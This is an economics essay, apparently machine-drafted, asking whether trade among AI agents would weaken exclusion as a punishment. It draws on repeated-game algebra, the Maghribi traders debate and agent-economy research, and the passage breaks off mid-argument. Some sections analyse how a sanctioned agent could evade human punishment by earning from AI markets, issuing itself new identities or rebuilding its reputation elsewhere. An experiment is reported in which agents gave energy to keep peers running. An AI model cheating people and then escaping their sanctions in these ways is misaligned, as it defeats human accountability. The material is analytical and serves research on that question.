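# Whether trade among AI agents would weaken exclusion as a punishment

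## Exclusion as a punishment, and what the excluded can earn elsewhere

Exclusion, also called ostracism, is the refusal of a whole group to trade with someone. Traders without access to a court have long used it to keep one another honest. Anyone who cheats one member loses the business of all the others. How much that hurts depends on what the cheat can earn elsewhere. A merchant with no other customers goes out of business, while one with an equally good market in the next town loses little more than the cost of moving there.

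The same question arises for AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out long tasks, including buying and selling, with little human supervision. If such agents came to trade mainly with one another, an agent that people refused to deal with might still earn income from other agents, and the threat of refusal would then be a weaker deterrent. No published work seems to make this whole argument. Its parts come from economic history, the theory of repeated games (in which players face the same choice again and again) and recent writing on economies of AI agents. Most of the historians and theorists were not writing about AI.

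### Why trade needs a threat

In most trades, one side pays, ships or lends first, and the other delivers later. The second side would profit from keeping the money or goods and delivering nothing. A buyer who foresees this does not pay in advance, so a deal that would have left both sides better off never happens. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, gives trade two requirements. People must recognise a deal as good for both of them, and they must be able to commit themselves to their side of it. The second requirement is the hard one to meet, because a cheat will promise to deliver as readily as anyone.

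Courts deter people from breaking promises by penalizing them. Where there are no courts, the usual substitute is to make a person's future income depend on how they behave now. In the simplest version, only the victim punishes the cheat, by never dealing with them again. Hajikhameneh and Rubin (2017), in *Exchange in the Absence of Legal Enforcement*, note that this works when the two parties have much to gain from continuing to deal with each other and few outside options that would pay as well. It often fails in large groups, where people do not know one another's histories, because a cheat who can quickly find a new partner loses almost nothing.

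Under community enforcement, the stronger arrangement, people stay honest because every member of a group punishes a cheat, not only the victim. *The Evolution of Norms* reserves the term "social norm" for rules that also oblige unaffected third parties to punish. The classic formal treatment, Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), shows that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only their own experience. It also shows that a community can reach any outcome that benefits everyone if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that the community systematically updates.

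The two results require different punishments. Without labels, members cannot single out the offender. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* describes the "contagion strategies" that theorists have proposed for large groups with little information. Under these strategies, one act of cheating sets off a spreading refusal to cooperate, and fear of that spread deters the first act. Innocent members suffer along with the cheat. Exclusion punishes only the cheat, but it requires far better information. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore consider it strongest in small groups, whose members can observe one another accurately.

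### What a group needs before it can exclude anyone

Members can exclude a cheat only if they hear about the cheating, and victims may not bother to tell them. A victim who writes to everyone does all the work of warning them but gains little from it, having no plans to deal with the cheat again. Hajikhameneh and Rubin contrast the diamond trade, where members of the trading clubs could easily pass on news by fax, with the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean, who wrote long letters about agents they suspected. However, Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, deny that the Maghribi coalition existed.

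AI agents could presumably share a blacklist, a record of parties that members of a group should not trade with, in seconds. But the blacklist would be of little use unless agents had lasting identities. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observed that systems for identifying and registering AI agents were still missing, and warned that without robust record-keeping, agents might be able to erase or falsify their own histories.

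Members also have to agree on what counts as cheating, and the facts are often unclear. A partner who reports that goods spoiled on the way may be telling the truth or may have sold them. Hajikhameneh and Rubin studied this problem in a laboratory experiment. Each session had 12 principals and 12 agents, who played for 12 periods and never met the same partner twice. A principal could keep a safe sum or entrust it to an agent. An agent who split the return earned twice the safe sum, and one who kept everything earned four times the safe sum. A principal who received nothing could give the agent a permanent bad reputation that all later partners would see. This was free in some sessions and carried a fee in others.

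Depending on the session, there was a 0, 5, 10 or 30 percent chance that the principal's share would vanish even though the agent had split the return honestly. The principal could not tell this bad luck from theft. At 5 percent, the players' total earnings were no lower than with no uncertainty, even though chance destroyed some of the money. Principals had become more willing to trust agents with bad reputations, perhaps because an honest agent could now get a bad mark through bad luck. At 30 percent, principals were less willing to trust agents with either good or bad reputations, and total earnings fell.

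The result at 5 percent is good for the volume of trade but less good for deterrence, since a bad reputation that others partly ignore is a smaller punishment. It also bears on whether members will refuse to deal with a cheat, which exclusion requires even when the deal may be profitable. Posner and Rasmusen's *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* lists "multilateral-costly" sanctions as a separate category from guilt, shame and several others. Hajikhameneh and Rubin cite the pair's work for the example of the Amish, who shun people who break church rules. This kind of punishment breaks down quickly once some members stop taking part.

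A group with good information, clear rules and loyal members can still fail to deter a cheat who can earn a return elsewhere. The experiment did not vary what agents could earn elsewhere, so it gives no guide to how much this matters, but a little algebra does.

### The condition for honesty

Suppose an agent in good standing earns an inside income of v per period from the group. Its outside option, w, is what it can earn per period after the group excludes it. It can cheat a trading partner for a one-time extra profit of g, the gain from cheating. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to next period's income relative to this period's. Income two periods away has a weight of δ², and so on.

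An honest agent earns v now and v in every later period. A cheat earns v + g now and w in every later period. Cheating therefore brings g at once and costs v − w in each period after that. Seen from today, those losses come to δ(v − w) + δ²(v − w) + δ³(v − w) and so on without end, a series whose sum is δ(v − w)/(1 − δ). The agent does at least as well by staying honest when

g ≤ δ(v − w)/(1 − δ).

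Exclusion deters cheating only if the profit from cheating once is no larger than the present value of all the income that exclusion takes away. That loss depends on v − w, the gap between what a member earns in the group and what it could earn elsewhere. A rise in w weakens the threat exactly as much as an equal fall in v, so if members' prospects elsewhere improve, the group has to offer them more to keep them as honest as before.

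As an invented example, let v = 10, g = 50 and δ = 0.9, so that the multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is 9. If the excluded agent can earn nothing elsewhere (w = 0), its future loss is 90, which exceeds 50, so it stays honest. Exclusion no longer deters the agent once 9 × (10 − w) drops below 50, which happens when w rises above 4.44, less than half of v.

A more patient agent is much harder to tempt. At δ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99 and the ceiling on w rises to 9.49, so exclusion deters the agent until the outside option is nearly as good as the inside income. The last column below shows the lowest δ at which an agent stays honest, g/(g + v − w), which comes from solving the same condition for δ.

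| Outside option w | Future loss at δ = 0.9 | Future loss at δ = 0.99 | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 990 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 54 | 594 | 0.893 |
| 5 | 45 | 495 | 0.909 |
| 8 | 18 | 198 | 0.962 |
| 9.5 | 4.5 | 49.5 | just above 0.990 |

An agent's patience, δ, depends on how likely it is to survive to receive future gains, as well as on how much it cares about them. If it has a one-in-ten risk of being shut down in each period, its δ cannot exceed 0.9, however much it cares about the future.

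The formula also assumes that the group always discovers cheating and never readmits the cheater. If the group discovers the cheating only half the time, the expected loss at δ = 0.9 and w = 0 falls from 90 to 45, and cheating becomes profitable even for an agent that can earn nothing elsewhere. The formula counts only income. The guilt and shame on Posner and Rasmusen's list may keep a person honest even when cheating would be profitable, but we can't safely assume they do the same for a program.

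The nearest published result is for two players. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda (2009), in *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma with Outside Options*, study a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The game continues only if both agree to keep playing. When the outside option is fixed and worth more than mutual cheating, the players need a higher discount factor to sustain cooperation than in the ordinary repeated game. That matches the direction of the last column, though the model has no group that expels anyone.

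Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda find that an uncertain outside option may make cooperation easier than a fixed one with the same average value. An excluded agent's earnings in an untried market would surely be uncertain, so their average value alone may not determine how much they weaken the threat of exclusion.

Outside options can even help honest trade. In *Cooperation When Surrounded by Exploiters*, Moav, Pascali and Pauzner consider a population whose members meet at random and include many impatient exploiters whom nobody can recognise. If everyone has to take part, even patient people fail to cooperate. An outside option makes taking part voluntary, and cooperation then becomes possible however small the share of patient people. This result concerns who chooses to enter a market, while the honesty condition concerns what happens to a member caught cheating, so both effects could operate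 at once.

### Whose income is at stake

In an AI-to-AI market, the buyer and seller are both AI agents that act without human approval of each deal. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use a broader term, "sandbox economy", for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They doubt that such an economy could be completely sealed off from the human one and still have value.

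Today's AI agents act for deployers, the people or firms that run them and own what they earn. In an example from *Virtual Agent Economies*, two personal assistants bid for the same holiday accommodation, each on behalf of its own user. One gives way, and the other pays it for doing so in a virtual currency. The assistant that gave way can then spend this money on other requests from its user, but neither assistant has money of its own.

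For an agent of this sort, v, w and g in the honesty condition are the deployer's. The deployer loses the income if people refuse to deal with the agent, and the deployer decides whether cheating is worth it. The deployer may also have other lines of business, or may retire the agent and start another under a new name. On the other hand, a victim can often find and sue the deployer, so exclusion need not deter cheating on its own.

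An agent with its own income would be a different case. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways the law might make AI agents accountable. One is to register every agent that enters contracts to an identified human or organisation that is responsible for whatever it does. This is difficult, they note, because few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and instructions to agents are becoming as general as "go make $1 million". The other is to grant agents legal personhood, as the law does for corporations. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, and it would need assets under its own control that a court could seize.

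The second arrangement is the only one in which exclusion would deprive the agent of something it legally owned. Even then, the threat would work only on an agent that valued future income. Hadfield and Koh note that developers typically train agents for narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and that nobody can be sure what a given agent is optimising. An agent indifferent to its later earnings effectively has a δ close to zero and would cheat even without an outside option.

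w depends partly on permeability, which is how freely goods, money and contracts pass between an agent economy and the human economy. This is true whether the agent or its deployer keeps the money. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, and they stress that no single actor controls how permeable it is.

There are four views of the question, each with a different expectation about w. The first is that AI-to-AI markets would offer an excluded agent a living so close to the one it had lost that exclusion by humans would no longer deter it. The second is that the agent would still need things that humans control, and could earn very little anywhere without them. The third is that AI traders might also shun an agent known to have cheated humans, so that one offence would shut it out of both economies. The fourth is that the outcome depends on the rules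 at the border between the two economies, which would determine what an excluded agent could earn and spend.

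## Why exclusion worked among medieval traders, and what the models assume

The usual example of community enforcement is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa, Sicily and Spain who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. The economic historian Avner Greif used their letters to argue that fear of exclusion kept traders honest, and he built a formal model of how it could have. The model is useful even to someone who doubts the history, because it includes what an excluded agent could earn elsewhere. Greif also asked why a cheat didn't just work for somebody else.

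### Agents overseas

A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) who wanted to sell goods in Palermo could sail there with them or send them to an agent. Using an agent saved him the cost and danger of the voyage, but he could not watch what the agent did with his property. The agent might report a lower price than the buyer had paid and keep the difference. He might also neglect the goods or run off with them.

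Nearly everything historians know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left unwanted writings that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 of its documents on traders, most of them letters between merchants and agents. The letters contained business news as well as praise and complaints about other traders.

*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) argues that these letters made a "coalition" of traders possible. Members hired one another as agents, and no member would hire an agent who had cheated any other member. Members could also cheat such an agent in return without penalty.

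Greif's best-known example is Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem. In 1055, by Greif's account, people accused Abun of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Word spread, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent. They used him again only after he compensated the victim.

### Why a merchant would refuse to hire a cheat

Most of the merchants who stopped hiring an agent who had cheated had lost nothing to him themselves, so they needed some other reason to turn away a capable agent. In Greif's model, they turn him away because they would have to pay a known cheat more to keep him honest.

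The model has many merchants and more agents than merchants. An employed agent can be honest and take his wage, W, or cheat and take a larger sum, α. A merchant fires an agent who cheats, and no other merchant hires him afterwards. An agent without work earns w, the outside option. Honest agents also lose their jobs with probability τ in each period, because a merchant goes bankrupt or the trade moves elsewhere. An honest agent who is out of work finds a new job with probability h.

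A merchant has to pay an agent enough to make keeping the job worth more than stealing. The lowest wage that does this rises with α and w, and also with τ, because a job that may end anyway is less worth protecting. It falls if agents are more patient or if honest agents find new work more easily. Greif's version also allows for some merchants hiring a known cheat, and the wage must be higher if this is more likely.

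A merchant would have to pay a known cheat even more to keep him honest. If an honest agent loses his job through bad luck, his good name helps him find another. A cheat has no such prospects to lose, so he risks less by cheating again. Merchants therefore prefer to hire honest agents, even if they think the cheat is no worse a person.

Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, restates the model for the case in which nobody rehires a cheat. Let V be the lifetime value of a job to an honest agent, and U the value of being out of work with a good name. Then

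V = W + δ(1 − τ)V + δτU

U = hV + (1 − h)(w + δU).

An agent who cheats gets α now and w in every later period, which is worth α + δw/(1 − δ) today. The merchant must set W high enough for V to be at least that large. Solving for the lowest such wage gives

W = w + k(α − w),

where k is (1 − δ)[1 + δτ(1 − h)/(1 − δ(1 − h))]. The same formula gives the wage for a known cheat if h is zero, and k is then 1 − δ(1 − τ), which is larger. If honest agents never lost their jobs (τ = 0), the two wages would be equal, and the formula would be the honesty condition of the previous section solved for the inside income.

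As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, τ = 0.1, h = 0.5 and α = 50. Suppose a merchant earns 60 per period with an agent and 50 without one, so an agent is worth at most 10 per period to him.

| Outside option w | Lowest wage for an honest agent | Lowest wage for a known cheat | Extra cost of the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.41 | 9.50 | 4.09 |
| 4 | 8.98 | 12.74 | 3.76 |
| 5 | 9.87 | 13.55 | 3.68 |
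| 8 | 12.54 | 15.98 | 3.44 |

Other merchants refuse to hire a cheat because he costs more than an honest agent, and this extra cost shrinks only slowly as w rises. An honest agent's wage rises much faster, by about 0.89 for each extra unit of w. Once w passes about 5.15, that wage exceeds the 10 he adds to a merchant's income, so merchants stop hiring, even though hiring could still benefit both sides. At w = 8, for instance, an agent would give up only 8 of his own income to add that 10.

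So in this model, when a good living is available elsewhere, merchants expect theft and do not hand over their goods. This reduces trade without causing a wave of theft, so a count of cheating would miss the damage.

As δ approaches 1, the wage falls towards w, but it never falls below it.

### Why the victim would fire him

Harbord noticed that this argument explains why other merchants avoid a cheat but not why the victim fires him. If only the victim knows about the theft, the agent's prospects with other merchants are as good as before, and the old wage will keep him honest from now on. A replacement would be no better, and finding one takes time and money, so the victim does best to say nothing and keep the cheat. Agents can work this out too, so they all cheat, and no merchant hires anyone.

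The difficulty goes away if every merchant can see every theft, but Harbord doubts that the Maghribis could. One trader wrote to a correspondent that a consignment belonged to a third man and that nobody else knew this. The model therefore has to include a reason for the victim to tell the others about the theft.

Harbord drew on Greif's own evidence, in which the Maghribis were supposed to have shunned a cheat only until he compensated his victim. In Harbord's version, the victim fires the agent unless he pays compensation at once, and other merchants refuse to hire him until he pays. The victim can now gain by enforcing the punishment, and the agent pays because he wants to work again.

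The agent will pay at most α − W to keep his job. In the example, that is 44.59 if he can earn nothing elsewhere and 40.13 if he can earn 5. The victim never recovers the whole 50, and recovers less when the agent has better prospects elsewhere.

Compensation also gives merchants a reason to accuse honest agents. To deter this, Harbord assumes that a merchant caught lying loses protection against cheating for one period. In the example with w = 0, the group must expose at least 48 percent of false accusations to make them unprofitable. A group that readmits people for a payment therefore needs a reliable way to settle disputes.

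If exclusion is permanent and merchants sometimes mistake bad luck for theft, honest agents gradually get bad reputations. Harbord shows that cooperation collapses once too few agents remain whom anyone will hire. Letting agents pay compensation and start again avoids this.

### Why a cheat could not work for outsiders

An agent whom the Maghribis had dropped still lived in a port full of Muslim and Christian merchants who might have hired him. Merchant guilds that embargoed a city similarly worried that traders from elsewhere would take their place. In his 2006 book, *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*, Greif considers why a dropped agent did not go to work for these other merchants. He imagines two coalitions, each of which punishes agents who cheat its own members.

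Suppose a merchant from coalition B wants to hire an agent from coalition A. News about A's agents travels in letters between A's members, so the merchant cannot easily check the agent's record. If the agent robs him, he can complain to A's members, but they have good reason to ignore him. A merchant in A gains by dropping an agent only if other A merchants will drop him too, because the agent must then be paid more to stay honest. If A's members expect one another to ignore complaints from outside, each of them does best to ignore them too.

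The agent can therefore rob the B merchant and keep his reputation at home. To keep him honest, the B merchant would have to pay him much more than an A merchant would. With the numbers above and w = 0, a merchant from the agent's own group would have to pay him 5.41 if he is in good standing, while an outsider would have to pay 13.18. The agent is worth only 10, so no outsider hires him. Trade stays within each group even if neither group dislikes the other.

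However, the argument is less convincing for an agent whom A has already expelled. A's merchants won't hire him again, so a B merchant who knows about the expulsion has more leverage over him. If no other B merchant would hire him after a second theft, paying him 9.50 is enough to keep him honest, which is more than B's own agents cost but less than the 10 he is worth. B's merchants would turn him away only while they had enough agents of their own, which the model ensures by assuming that agents outnumber merchants. If B were short of agents, its merchants would profit from hiring him.

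### Whether the coalition existed

Edwards and Ogilvie went through the five cases that Greif had offered as direct evidence of collective punishment and rejected all of them. Greif (2012) defended all five in *The Maghribi traders*.

They disagree most sharply about Abun. In a letter of 1055, he complains that people answer his greetings by telling him he owes money. Some said 100 dinars and others 500, and by the time he wrote, the rumour had reached 1,000. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the letter does not clearly describe a commercial theft and could refer to a quarrel over debts or an inheritance. The letter places the rumours in Jerusalem, Alexandria and perhaps Fustat, all within about 315 miles of one another. Only one merchant, Naharay ben Nissim of Fustat, seems to have stopped writing to Abun, and the two were doing business again within four years. None of Abun's surviving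 letters mentions compensation.

They also thought that someone had accused Abun in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. He adds that Gil traced the missing money to the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who had died in Jerusalem. In another letter, Abun complained that nobody in "these lands" would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network.

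Greif has the stronger argument about whether gossip hurt Abun's business, but his claim about Sicily is much weaker. It depends on the likelihood that Hayyim, Abun's correspondent in Alexandria, passed the news to relatives in Sicily, and Greif himself calls the distance a marginal matter. Hayyim is also a poor example of an uninvolved merchant because, according to a footnote in Greif's reply, the dead trader was Hayyim's father.

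The case of Yahya, an agent in Tunisia, is better evidence that bystanders punished people. Around 1040, Ya'qub, a merchant in Fustat, accused him of failing to send on the proceeds of a sale. Ya'qub had already gone to court several times without result, and he threatened to make the affair known as far away as Jerusalem. People who owed Yahya money then refused to pay him. Edwards and Ogilvie say the debtors were withholding money from his late father's estate over a separate matter. Greif answers that it was the same dispute and that Yahya was liable for his father's debts. Yahya later appears on a list of people receiving charity, though that might be due to the debts rather than the loss of his reputation.

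There is also evidence that traders sometimes ignored warnings about a partner. Khalluf ben Musa of Palermo told his partner in Alexandria that he would never have gone into partnership with him if he had listened to what people said. Greif takes this as a sign of regret, but it also shows that Khalluf had heard the warnings and gone ahead anyway. Community enforcement fails if traders do this often.

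News could also travel slowly. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Edwards and Ogilvie estimate that word of a theft would have taken many months, possibly years, to reach every Maghribi. Greif replies that not everyone had to hear of it, as long as a merchant could ask about an agent before hiring him. This is a fair answer and makes exclusion much easier, but the merchant still has to know whom to ask and whether to believe the reply.

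The traders also had courts. Gil, whose editions of the letters both sides use, concluded that Maghribi business associations rested on deeds drawn up by a court, with some exceptions. Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, Greif (2008) counted the references to law in the documents and found that legal activity of any kind made up less than one percent of their content. In his 2012 reply, he says the studies Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain only four disputes over agency in Jewish courts and none in a Muslim court.

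Greif documents in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that Edwards and Ogilvie changed their position on the courts. In 2008 they called the legal system the traders' main way of enforcing contracts. By 2012 they thought the surviving documents were too unrepresentative to show how much the courts mattered in relations with agents. If the documents are that unrepresentative, Greif's count can't settle the question either. Lawsuits and exclusions may also be rare because the threat of them is credible enough to keep people honest.

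The evidence about trade with outsiders bears most directly on what an excluded trader could earn. Edwards and Ogilvie found many Maghribis who traded outside the group. One merchant ran his flax trade in Egypt with what a modern historian calls "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents". Another, in Sicily, co-owned a stock of oil with local Muslims and Jews. Greif had counted only two Muslims among the 97 traders in Naharay's letters, and he objects that a list of exceptions does not disprove a general rule.

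He also denies ever claiming that the coalition was exclusive. That is hard to reconcile with his 1989 definition, quoted by Edwards and Ogilvie, in which "each coalition merchant will employ only member agents". The two-coalition argument also requires the coalitions to be nearly exclusive. If Muslims and Maghribis could trust one another in business, perhaps because Muslim and Jewish judges cooperated on disputes between them, then an expelled Maghribi had other people he might work for. None of the five cases shows an expelled trader making his living among outsiders, and what such a trader could have earned is unknown.

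By 2012 the two sides were closer than their language suggests. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, but say it had no clear membership. Greif accepts that the traders used courts for many purposes. The two sides still disagree about how widely traders outside a victim's own circle joined in the punishment, and how much it could have achieved without legal backing.

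If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the model's best-known example does not support it, but its logic still holds. They agree that a group can deter cheating if its membership is stable and news travels quickly and accurately. They argue that the Maghribis did not meet these conditions. Without the Maghribi example, we would lack evidence that a large, scattered group ever relied on exclusion without help from courts.

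### Models with no way out

Greif's model includes an outside option, but the two papers that economists usually cite for community enforcement in general do not. One is Kandori's, described in the previous section. The other is Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), which showed that people who cannot recognise one another can sustain cooperation under a wider range of conditions than Kandori had found, and can recover it after a lapse.

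Both papers study a fixed population whose members are paired at random in every period. Each person can cooperate with their partner or cheat, but nobody can refuse to play or leave for another population. Someone who sets off a spreading refusal to cooperate must therefore keep meeting people from the same population, and eventually their own partners stop cooperating too. The worst they can expect is the income they get when everybody cheats.

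If members could leave, a cheat with somewhere better to go could escape the collapse by moving away, while those who stayed suffered it. Kandori's labels would prevent this only if the cheat's new trading partners could read them and cared about them. The theorems show that a community can keep its members honest when they have nowhere else to trade, but they do not establish how good the alternative has to be before the threat fails.

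## The view that AI-to-AI markets would make exclusion by humans too weak to deter

The first of the four views is that an agent could lose all its human customers and do nearly as well by trading with AI ones. The closest published statement of this view is in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on how AI could threaten human survival. *ARCHES* describes an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming. If machines could sustain and expand that economy without people, it argues, humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over them. This claim is about machines and people as a whole. A single agent that has cheated someone needs only enough AI customers to make up for the people who have dropped it, and it might find them long before machines in general could do without humans.

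### What an excluded agent could earn

The outside option, w, has several parts. Let u be the income per period that an agent could earn in the AI-to-AI market. Let b be the share of that income it loses because some AI traders honour the human blacklist, and let c be the extra amount it pays for inputs after exclusion, for instance because it has to rent computing capacity from a dearer seller. Then

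w = (1 − b)u − c.

In the running example (v = 10, g = 50, δ = 0.9), exclusion deters the agent if w is at most 4.44. Now suppose u = 8, b = 0 and c = 1. The excluded agent then earns w = 7, so it loses only 3 per period. Its discounted future loss is 27, which is less than the 50 it gains by cheating.

Exclusion by humans can fail to deter even when the AI market is much worse than the human one. With b and c unchanged, deterrence fails once u exceeds 5.44, little more than half of what people pay. To restore deterrence at u = 8, AI traders' refusals would have to cost the agent about a third of its AI income or, with no refusals, its inputs would have to cost at least 3.56 more per period.

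Setting b at zero is an assumption, but Greif's argument about two coalitions gives some reason for it, because members of one group gain little by punishing someone who cheated the other. The result depends more on the assumption about patience. At δ = 0.99, the future loss is 297 and the same agent stays honest.

Exclusion may also be temporary. Suppose that an excluded agent has a chance r, in each period, of getting back its old standing among people. It then loses income only until it returns, and the future loss becomes

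δ(v − w)/(1 − δ(1 − r)).

With r = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and no outside income, this comes to 47.4, so the agent would cheat even if it had nowhere else to trade.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses one way an excluded agent could return to trading with people. In its model, an agent can cheat, abandon its identity and start again under a new one. The model separates the quality of an agent's ratings from the length of the record behind them, so a newcomer with perfect ratings still attracts little business. If people trust ratings given by AI traders, an AI-to-AI market could shorten the wait by letting the agent build a record there under its new name before offering itself to people again.

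Gatta and colleagues also assume that the gain from cheating grows with an agent's reputation, because customers trust a well-regarded agent with more. An agent with a better reputation therefore has more to lose, but it can also steal more. The running example leaves this out because it holds g at 50.

### Whether AI traders need human customers

One objection is that AI agents' money ultimately comes from people, so an AI market could not pay anyone for long without human demand. That describes the present economy fairly well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over more work, puts US consumer spending at around 70 percent of GDP.

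The economist Anton Korinek thinks that an economy could nevertheless work without human buyers. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines alike. Both supply labour, and both use up resources to keep going, people in the form of food and machines in the form of electricity and repairs. Either population grows when it gets more than its upkeep and shrinks when it gets less. In his simplest example, total output is

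T^α (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1 − α),

where T is a fixed resource such as land or energy, Lₕ and Lₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the fixed resource matters.

Take away the people and set T at 1. If each machine needs upkeep s, the machine population settles at the level where upkeep uses up all output:

sLₘ = (AₘLₘ)^(1 − α).

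With invented values of α = 0.5, Aₘ = 4 and s = 1, that happens when there are four machines, which produce 4 units and use all 4 for their upkeep. This upkeep is the only demand in the economy. Korinek calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". Eight months later, in his talk *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he listed the feasibility of a "machine-only" economy among his main results.

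His model contains no cheating or sanctions, and it shows only that such an economy could keep going once it existed. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines how one could come about. Savings from people's wages now pay for part of investment. Automation could do without those savings only if it yielded enough to maintain its own equipment, add capacity and improve the technology.

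However, an excluded agent could earn a good income even without a machine-only economy. Suppose an AI agent sells market reports to people and hires an excluded agent to clean the data. The excluded agent's income comes from human customers, who may never learn that it exists. Those customers threaten its income only if they find out which agents their suppliers hire and object to them.

In the steady state of Korinek's model that supports the most people, humans collect all the income from land and energy, and machines earn just enough to keep running. He describes these machines as "emancipated but broke". If competition held every agent's earnings to the cost of its upkeep in both markets, v and w would be nearly equal, and an agent would lose very little income if it lost its human customers. An AI market can therefore weaken exclusion without making any agent rich, as long as working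 for people pays no better.

### Wallets and identities of their own

An agent that people have stopped dealing with would still need a way to take payment and buy computing capacity. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a system that would supply both without a human sponsor. Each agent would generate a pair of cryptographic keys as its identity and control its own wallet. Owners of processors would advertise their capacity and prices on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central operator, and agents would bid for that capacity with money they had earned. When one agent hired another, a program on the blockchain would hold the payment and release it once the work had passed a check.

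Under this scheme, an agent could pay for computing, storage and other agents' labour from its own earnings. An open market in capacity would keep c low, because a seller of processor time would not need to know what the buyer had done to its human customers. The effect on b is less clear. Xu wants agents to carry "negative credentials", verifiable records of misbehaviour that AI traders could consult. But an agent that can issue its own identity could presumably issue itself a new one and leave the bad record behind.

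Xu says that agents do not yet have this independence. They cannot own assets or take payment directly, and somebody else holds the bank account or the keys. He would at first make the human sponsor liable for an agent's conduct, and only later rely on insurance and on deposits the agent puts up. Until then, victims could sue the sponsor, much as they can often sue a deployer today.

Developers have already built or proposed some of the tools AI agents would need to trade with each other. Gatta and colleagues describe x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software buy data and computing over the web. They also describe two proposed standards for the Ethereum blockchain, one for registries of agents' identities and reputations and one for holding payment until a job is done. Banks and card networks are involved as well. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart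 Contracts* (2025) lists products that let agents make purchases for consumers through ordinary accounts. These tools make AI-to-AI trade possible, but their existence doesn't establish how much of it takes place.

### Experiments on exchange among AI agents

Agents with wallets might still not support one another unless somebody told them to. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether exchange would arise without such instructions. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six initially identical agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and stopped running when it had none left.

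New energy came only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could send messages, elect a leader and give energy to one another. Each world lasted up to 25 days. In half of the 12 main worlds, the elected leader decided who could work on which puzzle, while in the other half the system assigned puzzles at random.

The experimenters first ran a separate world without puzzles, where agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing to one another. In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, about a seventh of what they earned from puzzles. Some were loans. Agents also promised access to puzzles in return for votes, and a few delivered it. Two of these worlds had no transfers, although their agents had the same tools.

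The transfers sometimes kept an agent running. In 34 cases, the recipient had too little energy to cover the next daily deduction, and in 30 of them it was still running after that deduction was due. In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents keep running without energy. Those agents made one transfer in total, compared with 41 in the four matching worlds where running out of energy ended an agent's participation. Removing an instruction to survive, by contrast, made little difference to how often agents kept one another running.

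AI agents will sometimes give or lend to one another without instructions, and they do it more when a peer's continued operation depends on it. But the agents in this experiment were far from supporting themselves through one another. In the main worlds they earned 944 units, ran up charges of roughly 3,800, and covered most of the difference from their starting energy. All new energy came from tasks that the experimenters supplied, so transfers only moved it around. The experiment also did not include an agent that had cheated a person and then sought work among its peers, which is the case that would reveal b.

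*Diagon* (2026), a test market for hired work, is closer to ordinary trade. Its agents returned to the same partners far more often than would be expected by chance, and employers with worse payment records tended to finish poorer. This suggests that AI traders respond to how a partner has treated other AI traders. An agent that had cheated only people might keep a clean record in such a market.

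More basically, outside options may not influence these agents as the algebra assumes. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports simulated markets in which sellers know more than buyers about what the buyer needs. Some AI buyers kept returning even when they were earning less, on average, than they would have by staying out. Some AI sellers accepted losses when they could have earned zero by not trading. Hadfield and Koh note that researchers also disagree about whether language models have stable preferences.

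An agent that ignores w will not be tempted to cheat when w rises. But there is also little reason to expect the threat of losing v to keep such an agent honest, so this finding is hardly reassuring about exclusion.

### A market that undermined an older form of trade

Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, modelled how a new market can weaken an older arrangement in which people punish cheats by no longer dealing with them. Some people in her model trade in pairs. They do each other unpaid favours as long as the burden is below an agreed limit, and if one partner refuses such a favour, the relationship ends. Everyone else buys and sells for money in an anonymous market, where it takes time to find a trading partner. Anyone in a pair can leave for the market.

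Suppose a favour costs C. Let R be the lifetime value of the relationship and M the lifetime value of starting afresh as a seller in the market. Here δ is the discount factor for half a period, the time it takes to travel from one producer to another. A person who wants nothing from their partner that day will still do the favour if

C ≤ δ²R − δM.

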